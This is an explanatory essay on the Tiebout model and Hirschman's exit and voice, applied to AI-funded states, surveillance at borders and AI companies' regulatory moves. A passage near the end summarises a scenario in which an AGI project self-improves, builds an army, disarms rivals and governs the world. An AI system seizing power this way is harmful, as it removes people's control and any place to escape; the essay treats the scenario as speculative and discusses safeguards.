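# The Tiebout model and exit as a check on governments and regulators in the age of AI

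## How the freedom to leave is supposed to discipline a government

The Tiebout model is a theory in public economics about how people choose among local governments. The American economist Charles Tiebout proposed it in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He argued that people who can move between towns show what they want from government, and what they will pay for it, by settling where the taxes and services suit them best. Economists call this Tiebout sorting, and the popular phrase is "voting with your feet". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), another economist, Albert Hirschman, considered leaving more broadly. Someone unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or can stay and try to change it by complaint, protest, lobbying or the vote, which he called voice.

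Together, the two ideas support the common hope that a government has a reason to treat people well if they can leave. The corresponding fear is that companies will leave any jurisdiction (a territory with its own government and rules) that regulates them. Both now figure in disputes over the states that use artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. Tiebout's own result is too narrow to fully justify the hope.

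### Tiebout's model

Tiebout was answering two older colleagues, Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, who had found a flaw in how people pay for public goods. Samuelson defined a public good as one that a person can use without leaving less for others, such as national defence. A shopper who wants bread has to pay for it, so the baker learns what it is worth to her. But if a town asks residents what a new park would be worth to them and taxes each according to the answer, a resident who would gladly pay $300 does better to say $50, because thousands of others are paying too and the park will be much the same. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's 1954 claim that everyone has a selfish interest in giving such "false signals". If all residents do this, the town cannot find out how big a park to build. Samuelson and Musgrave concluded that no market could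 settle how much of a public good to provide, which left the decision to politics. Tiebout thought governments decided poorly, by guessing what a "typical voter" wanted.

According to *The Tiebout Model at Fifty* (Fischel 2006), Tiebout first offered his reply in Musgrave's graduate seminar at Michigan, in a tone that left Musgrave unsure whether he was serious. A few years later, a colleague at Northwestern University complained about the cost of local services in Evanston, Illinois. Tiebout asked him why he didn't just move, and soon afterwards submitted the article. Samuelson thought the idea unrealistic and unattractive, and few economists took it up until 1969, when Wallace Oates linked it to property values.

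Tiebout built the argument on seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they go wherever best fits their tastes, which do not change.
2. They know how every community taxes and spends, and they act on what they know.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody down. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. There are no spillovers, meaning that one community's services neither help nor harm people outside it.
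6. Each package of services has a best community size, at which the cost per resident is lowest. Such a size exists because something, usually land, is in fixed supply.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, those above it try to shed them, and those at it try to hold steady.

Tiebout's example of the sixth assumption is a beach town. Given what its residents like, the best size is 13,000 people, who need 500 yards of beach. The town has 600 yards, so it cannot double to 26,000 people, who would need 1,000. Zoning laws and quiet understandings among estate agents help keep the population at about 13,000, and anyone who comes later must look elsewhere. If there is an identical town along the coast, the latecomer loses nothing. If the closest match has a worse beach, the latecomer settles for less than the ideal, but the more similar towns there are, the smaller the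 shortfall.

Moving to a town shows what a person wants, much as a purchase does in a shop. A person who wants the beach town's services has to live there and pay its taxes, so they no longer gain by understating what they want. Tiebout gives the example of a rise in lifeguards' wages. Taxes go up in every town with a beach, and residents who care little for the sea consider whether the tax they would save inland is worth the cost of moving. If enough of them leave, the country employs fewer lifeguards, much as shoppers buy less of a good when its price rises. Tiebout also tried a purer version with an unlimited number of towns, in which everybody finds an exact match, but set it aside because the solution might amount to making each person a separate municipal government.

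### Fixed budgets and a footnote

In the strict version of Tiebout's model, governments do not respond to residents' wishes, though readers often take the paper as proof that competition for residents makes governments behave. Each town's pattern of taxes and spending is fixed, and people move among the towns until they find one that suits them. A town that is too small may advertise for newcomers, but it does not change what it offers them. Tiebout writes that governments make no attempt to "adapt to" the people, and that those drawing the right number of residents are "adopted by" the economic system.

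Tiebout's claim that rivalry between towns disciplines officials is in a footnote. In the main text, he assumes that either capable city managers or competition from other towns forces towns to keep their costs down. In the footnote, he argues that a manager or elected official whose costs run above those of similar towns "will find himself out of a job", because the public dislikes paying taxes and can look up what other towns spend. That is plausible, but it is an observation about American local government, and the model doesn't prove it. It also depends less on exit than it seems to, because voters or a council have to dismiss the official, and they can do so after comparing their town's costs with its neighbours', even if no household moves away.

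Tiebout notes other limits. In another footnote he says that the argument also applies to American states, but "with less force". He treats moving as a cost of registering demand, and says that the higher this cost, the worse the result. A town also gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. Where such spillovers are large, he thinks joint government may be the answer, and cites the state police and the FBI. But if merging police forces left one community with less protection than before, he would not accept the economic case for the merger unless someone had first settled how to weigh that community's loss against another's gain.

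Later mathematical work supports his caution. In *Multidimensional free-mobility equilibrium*, Savvateev, Sorokin and Weber (2018) proved that under broad conditions people can distribute themselves among communities so that nobody wants to move, given where everyone else lives. That distribution can still be wasteful, either because of spillovers or because there are the wrong number of communities, for instance so many that each resident pays a large share of some town's fixed costs. A wasteful distribution can also last, because breaking it up may require a large group, or a group of people with quite different tastes, to move together.

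### A simple rule for exit as a check

To get from sorting to restraint takes a further step, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let *H* be what life here is worth to a resident, *E* what life elsewhere would be worth, and *M* the moving cost: everything the person gives up by going, including money, work, friends, a familiar language and any penalty for leaving. The resident leaves when

*E* − *M* > *H*.

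In an invented example, a resident values life here at 50 and life elsewhere at 45, and moving costs 20. Leaving would be worth 45 − 20 = 25 to the resident, so the government can make life here worse by 25 before the resident goes. If moving costs 40, leaving is worth only 5, and the government can make life worse by 45.

The government's room for abuse is therefore *H* − *E* + *M*. It grows by one point for each point that the moving cost rises or that life elsewhere gets worse. A government can gain more room by raising the moving cost, without improving anything.

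A departure restrains a government only if the government loses something it wanted to keep, such as taxes, skills or soldiers. An open border gives a ruler no reason to behave better if he is glad to see his critics leave. Much of Hirschman's work concerns that possibility.

### Hirschman on exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman thought that economists admired exit too much and political scientists noticed it too little. In a later essay, he recalled that he had treated exit as generally free of burden except where loyalty held people back, and voice as a burden because it takes time, effort and sometimes money. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings of students at Kent State University persuaded him that in some circumstances people do not consider protest a burden at all.

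When leaving is easy, the people most likely to demand improvement tend to leave first. If a school declines, the parents who care most about teaching are the most likely to take their children out, and they are also the ones who would have complained most to the head teacher. Once they have gone, the school hears fewer complaints and may get worse faster than if nobody could leave. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that makes members slow to leave. In the rule above it counts as part of the moving cost, so a bad government can govern worse before residents leave. Hirschman valued loyalty because it can keep demanding people in place long enough to be heard, and he thought officials listen more closely to a loyal member who could still leave.

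Hirschman's book said little about states. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978), which cites Tiebout, takes up the subject. It begins with societies that have no state, such as the Nambikuara of central Brazil. Families there leave a chief who demands too much or handles a food shortage badly, and join a band with a better chief. Exit restrains leaders in these societies, but it also goes with the absence of any large political organisation, and such peoples proved no match for the centralised states that arose elsewhere.

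In Europe, the movement of property restrained governments before the movement of people did. Land can't be moved, but by the eighteenth century merchants held much of their wealth in money, shares and bills of exchange (written orders to pay, which a trader could cash abroad). Montesquieu argued that because merchants could send this wealth anywhere without trace, kings could not seize it and had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Adam Smith likewise wrote that the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and would take it elsewhere if tax collectors pried too much. The French statesman Turgot extended the argument to people in 1778, predicting that the chance to emigrate to America would oblige European governments to be just.

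Hirschman admired Montesquieu's argument that exit defends people against arbitrary rule, but he thought exit had come to block reform. By the 1970s, he wrote, rich people often moved their money abroad when a government planned to tax their privileges or spread the gains from growth more evenly. A company's threat to leave a regulator is ambiguous in the same way, since it could restrain arbitrary rule or block reform. Differences in income and, in the United States, racial discrimination had also let some people leave the big cities while others could not, with what Hirschman called "appalling consequences" for the places left behind.

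The essay's evidence on emigration is mixed. Nineteenth-century European governments let people leave freely, partly because anarchists, socialists and other malcontents were among those going. Hirschman cites a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. He adds that many of the same countries were extending the vote at the time, perhaps because it felt safer to do so once the angriest people had left.

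Two twentieth-century governments came to see emigration as a threat. In the late 1950s about 15 of every 1,000 people were leaving Ireland each year, mostly for Britain, and in 1958 the country adopted a national economic plan meant to keep them at home. East Germany was similarly alarmed by the number of citizens leaving for West Germany, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall. The same pressure can therefore lead a government to make staying more attractive, as Ireland tried to do, or to make leaving harder, as East Germany did. It is also uncertain how far Ireland's response succeeded, since Hirschman left open whether emigration fell in the 1960s because the plan worked or because Britain's economy had less room for newcomers.

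Hirschman later revised his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), which examined how East Germans fled to West Germany in large numbers in 1989 while others protested at home. His earlier theory implied that the departures would weaken protest, but the two grew together and brought the government down. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at Leipzig who had watched it happen, pointed out that this contradicted the model. By Lohmann's account, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September, and more than 300,000 turned out on 6 November, days before the Wall fell. Some chanted that they wanted to leave, while others chanted that they were staying. Activists later explained to Hirschman that the second chant could mean "you won't get rid of us".

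It is uncertain how far the East German case generalises. East Germans had a larger, richer and freer German state next door, which few discontented peoples have, and their own government had spent decades suppressing both exit and voice. The case does show that departures need not silence those who remain. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reflection on Hirschman's ideas fifty years on, argues that political scientists have since focused so completely on exit that they neglect voice, the more direct way for citizens to influence a state.

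### Whether people do move

All of this assumes that people respond to what a place offers, and the evidence that they do is fairly good. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet*, tested this assumption using air pollution. They divided urban California into 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and compared the 1990 and 2000 census counts in each. They then matched the circles to plants that had to report toxic emissions to a federal register, first made public in 1989. To avoid mistaking the effects of a weak local economy for a dislike of pollution, they also compared circles within the same school district or postal code.

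Over the decade, circles that already had a polluting plant nearby in 1990 fell 10 to 16 percent behind unexposed circles in population. Circles that became exposed fell 5 to 9 percent behind, and those whose exposure ended gained 5 to 7 percent relative to those where it continued. Sparsely populated areas account for much of these differences. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, most of the estimates for existing exposure dropped to between 3 and 5 percent, and the effect of new exposure was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

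The study is good evidence for sorting but offers little evidence on whether exit disciplines governments. Its circles are not governments, and it does not test whether any official cleaned the air to win residents back. It also measures exit where leaving is easiest, since people who change neighbourhoods within a metropolitan area can stay near family and work. Banzhaf and Walsh expected most moves to be of this kind because those ties keep people in the area. Exposed areas also grew relatively poorer. De Silva (2024), in *Tiebout Sorting and Toxic Releases*, found a related pattern between counties, with relatively rich households moving to cleaner ones. Both findings fit Hirschman's complaint about unequal exit.

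An older objection is that most residents know little about what their town spends or how it compares with the next one, so they could hardly discipline its government. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) answers this objection with a survey of more than 500 households. It argues that markets do not need every customer to be well informed, because a minority who shop around can put enough pressure on sellers to improve the deal for everyone. The survey found a group of informed residents who could put the same pressure on towns. Fischel adds that a family already moving for a new job can compare schools and taxes with almost no extra effort, though he notes that American households had been moving less often in recent decades.

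The informed few protect everyone else more when a government is less able to treat residents differently. A town that has to offer everyone the same police force and tax rate must please the residents most likely to leave, and their neighbours benefit too. A government that can identify those residents and treat them differently can keep them without helping their neighbours. In the invented numbers above, it can take only 25 from the resident whose move would cost 20 and still take 45 from the neighbour whose move would cost 40.

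## Whether the freedom to leave still restrains a state that has AI

AI could change how hard it is for people to leave and how much a government loses when they do. Some writers expect technology to make exit easier and therefore a stronger check on governments. Others expect AI to make governments indifferent to departures or able to prevent them.

### Technology as a way out

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, made the hopeful case before today's AI, in Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* (2020), written for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book. He starts from Hirschman's observation that complaints carry more weight when the people complaining could leave. He argues that new technology can create a credible threat of exit without anyone having to emigrate or revolt.

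Thierer's main example is Uber and Airbnb. Economists had argued for decades that local taxi and hotel rules hurt consumers, but had made very little progress. The two companies launched without waiting for permission, won customers, and could then bargain with regulators from a stronger position. Thierer regards such acts as small rebellions that relieve political pressure. He expects cryptocurrencies, 3D printers and AI to make more such acts possible, though he grants that some uses of these technologies may need new rules.

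The example has little bearing on leaving a government. Passengers who switched to Uber stopped using licensed taxis but stayed in the same city under the same council. If the council gave way because the service was popular with voters, that was closer to voice than to exit. Ilya Somin, replying in the same issue of Cato Unbound, accepted that digital exit is useful but pointed out that political and religious refugees can often reach safety only by physically fleeing. People who move abroad for better work also gain something that digital substitutes generally can't provide.

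Technology can also make physical moves easier. Someone who works remotely can keep a job while changing countries, and machine translation helps people rent a flat or see a doctor in an unfamiliar language. If these lowered the moving cost in the earlier invented example from 20 to 10, the government's room to make life worse would shrink from 25 to 15. But remote work and machine translation don't replace friends and family or provide a visa.

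Balaji Srinivasan, an American investor, wants people to move in groups. His "network state" begins as an online community, then crowdfunds territory around the world and eventually gains diplomatic recognition from existing states, according to the definition quoted in the Global Governance Programme's *Functional local & network sovereignties*. Foresight Institute's *The Network State*, which summarises a talk by Srinivasan, adds that members could negotiate collectively with existing jurisdictions.

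This would address a weakness of ordinary exit. A household that moves alone leaves its friends behind, and no government is likely to notice it has left. If people move as a group, they keep many of their ties and may bring enough money and skill that a host government will bargain with them. Moving together could also break up the wasteful but lasting arrangements that Savvateev and colleagues described.

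But joining a community online does not release anyone from the state they live in. Econlib's *Balaji-land* gives the example of a homeowner in Silver Spring, Maryland, who would still owe taxes to the county, the state and the US Treasury. To escape those taxes, the owner would at least have to move, and would then live under another government.

The Network School, Srinivasan's own experimental community in Forest City, Johor, Malaysia, ran into this problem. It combined startups, residential life and self-improvement. On 21 July 2026 Johor's chief minister announced that the authorities had revoked its business licence, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026). They had been investigating alleged breaches of immigration law after social media users claimed that the school had helped Israelis to enter the country. Devi (2026), in *Malaysia’s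 Network School premises closed, signboards taken down and covered*, reported that local authorities gave different grounds, saying the company had broken its licence conditions and used its premises for unapproved purposes.

CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) concludes that would-be digital states still depend on the governments whose territory they occupy. That seems right, although one closure in Malaysia can't show how other hosts would behave. Future communities can avoid Malaysia, so they still have some leverage when choosing a host. They have much less once they settle, and if they gather in one place, the host can close the community by cancelling a single licence.

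### A state that no longer needs its people

A more pessimistic view is that people may remain free to leave but that governments will stop minding when they do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. They suggest that this dependence may matter even more than elections, and they describe how AI could weaken it in three areas:

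- **Tax.** A government that lives off skilled work has a reason to support education and innovation. If AI does much of the work, more of the revenue will come from AI profits, and that reason weakens.
- **Security forces.** Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that harms it too badly risks a coup, or a revolt that its forces do nothing to stop. Individuals can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons weaken both restraints.
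- **Law.** Human officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, it may become too complex for people to use in their own defence.

Their precedent is the rentier state, which funds itself with income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it has less need to bargain with everyone else.

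In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) adds that a nation's output, innovation and military power have always depended on the size, health and skill of its population. AI and humanoid robots could break that link for the first time, leaving the elite with no material interest in the public's welfare. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

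A state that gets most of its revenue from AI firms could gain when residents leave. Suppose first that residents pay 80 in tax and receive services costing 50, and the government uses the remaining 30 for other purposes. If a tenth of the residents leave, the state loses 8 in tax and saves 5 on services, so it is 3 worse off. If AI firms instead supply most of the revenue and residents pay only 20, the state loses 2 in tax when a tenth of them leave and still saves 5, so it is 3 better off.

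A departure switches between a gain and a loss for the state at the point where residents pay exactly what their services cost. In practice, the cost of services rarely falls in proportion to the population, since a road costs about the same to maintain for nine drivers as for ten. If the departure saves only 2 instead of 5, the state funded by AI breaks even and the state funded by residents loses 6, so the government that relies on AI revenue still has much less reason to care whether residents leave.

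People also differ from these averages. A government still benefits from keeping an engineer who pays far more in tax than she costs it, or anyone whose skills the AI industry needs. It might therefore let most people leave but stop a few, such as the founders of the AI company Manus, whom China has barred from leaving.

Leaving would still help the people who left if another country would take them. But if other states also lived on AI revenue, each new resident would cost them more than he or she paid, which would give them a reason to refuse arrivals. On the figures above, a country that admitted the departing tenth would be 3 worse off.

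### Whether governments would still want people

The budget example assumes that the state can collect the money, which is uncertain. Carvalho expects income tax to fall sharply just as more people need welfare payments, while AI companies shift profits to low-tax countries. He also imagines a rich family converting its car factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household. The family would then buy and sell very little, leaving few transactions to tax. A government left short of money in these ways might value its remaining taxpayers more.

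In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) worry that automation and profit-shifting will shrink public revenue, and that governments which do live on AI revenue will neglect their citizens. They propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small units of text for which AI companies bill. Governments would collect it where customers use the AI, and only on final consumption. A resident who bought AI services would therefore take some revenue away by leaving. A tax on the profits of data centres would not give the government the same reason to keep people.

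A more basic objection is that a democratic government answers to its voters, so it can't treat them as a cost to shed, even if they are a net drain on its budget. Governments already spend more on many children and pensioners than they collect from them, and do not try to drive them out, partly because parents and pensioners vote.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for explaining them, and a government that needed less from citizens would lose less by cutting back their rights. Carvalho argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes. If machines ran the factories and suppressed unrest, elites would have less to fear. This explains why elites accepted democracy, but institutions can outlast the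 conditions that produced them. The main dispute is whether voting would still restrain a state that no longer needed its voters, and no country has yet tested this.

Rulers also want people for reasons other than money. They may want soldiers, admirers or a larger nation, or they may care about their compatriots. Robots might replace the soldiers. Carvalho argues that AI would let the rich live apart from everyone else, weakening the shared identity that the other motives depend on. That is possible, but much more speculative than the argument about tax.

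Oil states offer the nearest evidence, and they differ widely. Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of resource-rich Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is far too sweeping, since Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to support their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues claim more carefully that resource revenue makes a state more independent of its citizens, which is easier to defend. What a government does with that independence seems to depend heavily on its existing institutions. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison with oil states may still understate the danger, because they need human officials, police and soldiers, and a state with advanced AI might not.

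### Surveillance as a barrier to leaving

A government that is glad to see people leave has no reason to stop them, so surveillance threatens exit mainly where the state wants to keep its people, as East Germany did, or fears what they might do abroad. Such a state could use AI at several stages of a departure, though older methods already work well at some of them.

The state could begin by looking for people who plan to leave. Messages, searches, bank transfers and house sales give clues, but governments have long collected more information than their staff could read. Volinz (2025) writes in *Authoritarian Surveillance* that AI is rapidly removing this limit, though "perhaps, wrongly". AI makes more difference here than at the later stages, because no police force could read everyone's messages by hand.

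A state needs only a clerk and a list of names to refuse or cancel passports, or to impose exit bans, which are orders forbidding named people to leave the country. AI might help officials decide whom to list, but the law and the border guards keep those people in.

Face recognition at the border can catch a traveller who is using someone else's documents. It can also record who has left, for instance to find out whether foreign visitors have overstayed their visas. It restricts exit only when officials use a match to stop someone from leaving, so face scans at an airport do not by themselves show that a country is holding its people captive.

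Finally, a government can pursue people who have already left. AI can help it find exiles and monitor what they post, but governments threatened exiles' relatives at home long before AI. These threats also make it harder for other people to leave, because leaving could put their own relatives in danger.

A 2022 case from China shows how digital controls can stop people travelling, although it involved only domestic travel. During the pandemic, China gave people a health code, usually green, yellow or red, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to prevent them from travelling to protest. The officials chose the targets themselves rather than using an AI prediction, but the system let them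 block many people remotely without arresting anyone.

In Moscow, by contrast, the subway's facial recognition system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Glukhin wasn't trying to emigrate, but a system that can find a known person in a subway could do the same at a border.

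### How well AI can watch a population

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can give rulers the control they hope for. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If officials set it low, they punish many innocent people and cause resentment, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Better software does not remove this tradeoff, because active dissidents are so rare.

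In their example, a population of a million includes ten real threats. A system that is 99 percent accurate will probably catch all or nearly all of them, but it will also flag 1 percent of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. The police must ignore most of the alerts or spend their time investigating innocent people.

The predictions also get worse because people change their behaviour once they know what the system detects, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Officials make the predictions worse still by distorting the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

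These are good reasons to doubt that AI can predict dissent, but they apply less well to emigration, because wanting to leave can be far more common than active opposition. If 50,000 people in the same million planned to emigrate, a system with the same accuracy would correctly flag 49,500 of them and wrongly flag 9,500 others, so about 84 percent of its alerts would be right. A government also may not need to predict anything, since it can require every traveller to show a passport. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well at identifying known people in controlled settings, and a border crossing is such a setting.

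Their point about resentment still applies. People who can't leave may direct their anger at the government instead. In October 2022, after nearly three years of strict pandemic controls in China, banners on a Beijing bridge attacked the surveillance state, and protests broke out in several cities the following month. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of the controls on 7 December, though it also detained or put pressure on some protesters.

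Surveillance can also deter people even when it works poorly. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates cannot tell whether a guard is watching. Someone who believes that border cameras never fail may not try to leave, so the belief raises the moving cost even if it is false. The effect weakens once people see the system make mistakes.

### When there is nowhere better to go

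All of these arguments assume that life is better somewhere else. If every destination adopted the same surveillance, and the value of life elsewhere in the earlier example fell from 45 to 25, the government could make life worse by 45 instead of 25 before people left, even though the border stayed open and moving cost no more.

Volinz argues that liberal democracies already make extensive use of methods once associated with authoritarian states, including spyware and pervasive monitoring, and that automated decisions are spreading in policing and migration management. Courts and elections can still restrain how some governments use these tools, so not all governments are equally dangerous. But a refugee can't assume that a democracy won't use them, and may first encounter them when applying to enter.

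A single world government would leave people nowhere to go. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how one might arise from the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. If AGI quickly improved itself far beyond human ability, the project might automate nearly all of the economy, build an army and disarm its rivals. It would then govern the world in practice, even if no one had planned it. The note calls the scenario speculative and says its likelihood depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is.

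Most of Forethought's suggested safeguards rely on shared control rather than exit. It prefers that a coalition of democratic countries run the project under a temporary agreement, so that if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. It also recommends giving countries outside the coalition credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty. If those assurances held, people might still have somewhere to escape to.

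Even where people have somewhere to go, their freedom to leave may not give a ruler the right to govern them. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, makes this argument about digital platforms, whose defenders say that unhappy users can always go elsewhere. Lazar, a philosopher, gives three reasons why this is not enough:

1. One person's consent may mean little when other people's choices determine the result. If enough people share their data, a user who refuses may face the same consequences anyway.
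2. A choice between awful regimes gives neither of them authority. Staying on one platform counts as consent only if there is a reasonable alternative, and that alternative has to be well governed itself.
3. An offer to take it or leave it does not treat people as equals, and gives them no share in deciding the rules they live under.

As Lazar notes, the argument applies with more force to states, which are harder to leave. But it concerns legitimacy rather than restraint, and a ruler with no right to govern might still behave better for fear that people will leave. Lazar thinks authority depends instead on people being able to resist those who govern them without great personal sacrifice. He also warns that easy exit can make good government harder, because effective rules need some central authority that people can't easily leave.

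## Whether AI companies can escape regulation by moving

AI companies might find exit easier than people do, because a company can move one part of its business at a time, while a person who emigrates has to go all at once. A company can register in one country, keep its engineers in a second, run its computers in a third and sell in all of them. But exit is easier for AI companies only if they can move the part of the business that makes a rule apply to them.

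Some people believe that strict rules drive AI companies to places with lax ones. Thierer, who argued for technology as a means of exit, calls this "innovation arbitrage" and welcomes it as pressure on governments to drop bad rules. Others fear a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions loosen their rules to attract or keep companies until all have weaker rules than their people want. Still others doubt that many companies would move, and see the threat as mostly a bargaining tool.

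AI companies themselves threaten to move. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules proved too hard to meet, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said within days that it had no plans to go. Abiri (2025) cites that report in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and also quotes statements OpenAI and Google made to the US government in 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine who won a global competition. The 2025 statements are about rules slowing American companies while Chinese ones catch up, which could happen even if no company moved.

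Abiri, a law professor, replies that a lead won by deregulation would not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. But rich countries tend to have both more regulation and more customers, and companies may come for the customers, which weakens this evidence against exit.

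### When competition for companies works

In a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, many small communities compete for capital that can move anywhere, and each sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. A looser limit attracts investment and raises residents' wages, but they also breathe the dirtier air. If the residents are alike and their community does not tax capital, they loosen the limit only while the extra income is worth more to them than the cleaner air they give up. Competition then leads to efficient standards, with no race to the bottom.

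A simplified version shows how this can fail. Suppose that loosening a rule brings a town extra income *G* and extra tax revenue *T*, and causes total harm *D*, of which a share *s* falls inside the town. If the investment would otherwise have paid the same tax elsewhere, the country as a whole gains only when

*G* > *D*,

but the town gains when

*G* + *T* > *sD*.

The two tests agree when the town collects no extra tax and suffers all the harm, as in Oates and Schwab's efficient case. Suppose a data centre would bring a town 8 in income and cause noise that its residents would pay 10 to avoid. The residents should refuse it, and they do if it pays no tax. If it also pays the town 5 in tax, they accept it because the town receives 13 in total, although another town could have collected the same 5.

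Oates and Schwab also found that competition can make pollution standards too lax or too strict when residents have different sources of income. A majority that lives on wages tends to accept too much pollution, and a majority with other income tends to accept too little.

Like Tiebout, they assumed that there were no spillovers. That is nearly true of a data centre's noise, but someone could use a dangerous AI model for a cyberattack on the other side of the world. If a model brings its host 8 in income and causes expected harm of 100, of which 2 percent falls on the host, the host gains 6 by allowing it while everyone else loses 98. The host would choose badly even if the company never threatened to leave, and such a threat makes the problem worse.

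American lawyers have had a similar argument about Delaware, where most of the largest US companies register. A company can register there without having offices or staff in the state, and Delaware law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders wherever it does business. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers, who strongly influence where a company registers, at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad legal protections, so managers had a reason to choose good law. Later studies of share values have not settled the matter.

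Winter's reply is much less reassuring for AI. Investors can look up the law before they buy shares and offer less if they dislike it. The victims of a cyberattack may never have dealt with the company that built the model, so their losses need not affect its share price unless a court or regulator makes the company pay.

### What a company gains by moving

A company can escape a location-based rule by moving away, because the rule applies only while the company or its equipment is in the territory. A market-access rule applies to any company that serves customers there, so a company can escape it only by giving up those customers. A company's headquarters and legal registration can also move years apart. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 but stayed registered in Delaware until 2024.

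| What the company moves | What it may escape | What it still has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Legal registration | The old state's law on directors and shareholders | Nearly all rules about its products |
| Headquarters | Some local taxes and duties | The rules of every market where it sells |
| Staff | Local employment law | Market rules, and any export controls on what the staff know |
| Data centres | Local rules on noise, land, water and power | Market rules on the models that run there |
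| Products, by withdrawing them from a market | That market's product rules | The rules wherever it still sells or operates |

The EU AI Act is largely a market-access law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, explain that it covers companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, and companies abroad whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Some foreign providers have to appoint a representative in the EU. Fines for the worst violations run to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. A company that moved from Paris to Singapore but kept selling to French customers would still have to comply.

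Yew and colleagues look for ways to avoid the Act's requirements while complying with its wording. A company could run its AI abroad and have a person there read the output before making a decision about someone in Europe. It might then argue that the European received a human decision rather than the output of an AI system. The drafters partly foresaw this, and the Act's preamble covers output intended for use in the EU, but a company could still dispute who made the decision. A company could also train its models abroad. The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and lawyers disagree about whether that law covers training done elsewhere.

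Courts may not accept the argument that a law does not apply because a company processes data on remote servers. Google argued this when it was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, but the court refused to dismiss the case because people in Illinois had taken the photographs and uploaded them from there. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU's AI Act by mid-2025, so most of their examples are predictions. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which might keep a small firm out of Europe but is very little for a large developer to pay for access to the whole EU.

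EU member states could also compete with one another for AI companies. The Act requires them to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them, and some governments hope their sandboxes will attract AI businesses. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national regulators may interpret the Act differently and that companies may shop around for the most convenient one. A company that did so could still sell throughout the EU, but the benefit would be limited because sandboxes can't relax the Act's rules or guarantee that a product meets them.

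### Strict rules that spread, and products that stay away

Market-access rules can also make standards stricter elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car emissions, which other states copied. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making a separate product for each market would cost more.

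This effect is stronger for some AI rules than for others. A developer that has tested a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy one government doesn't need to repeat the tests for the next, but it can easily add an age check to a chatbot in one state and leave it out in another. Governments can also copy one another directly. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful models, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

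A company with many customers in a jurisdiction is often better off staying and arguing than leaving. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI negotiated over a Californian law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Because the law could set a national standard, OpenAI had a strong reason to influence its wording. OpenAI used what Hirschman calls voice, although few citizens could get lawmakers to listen as closely.

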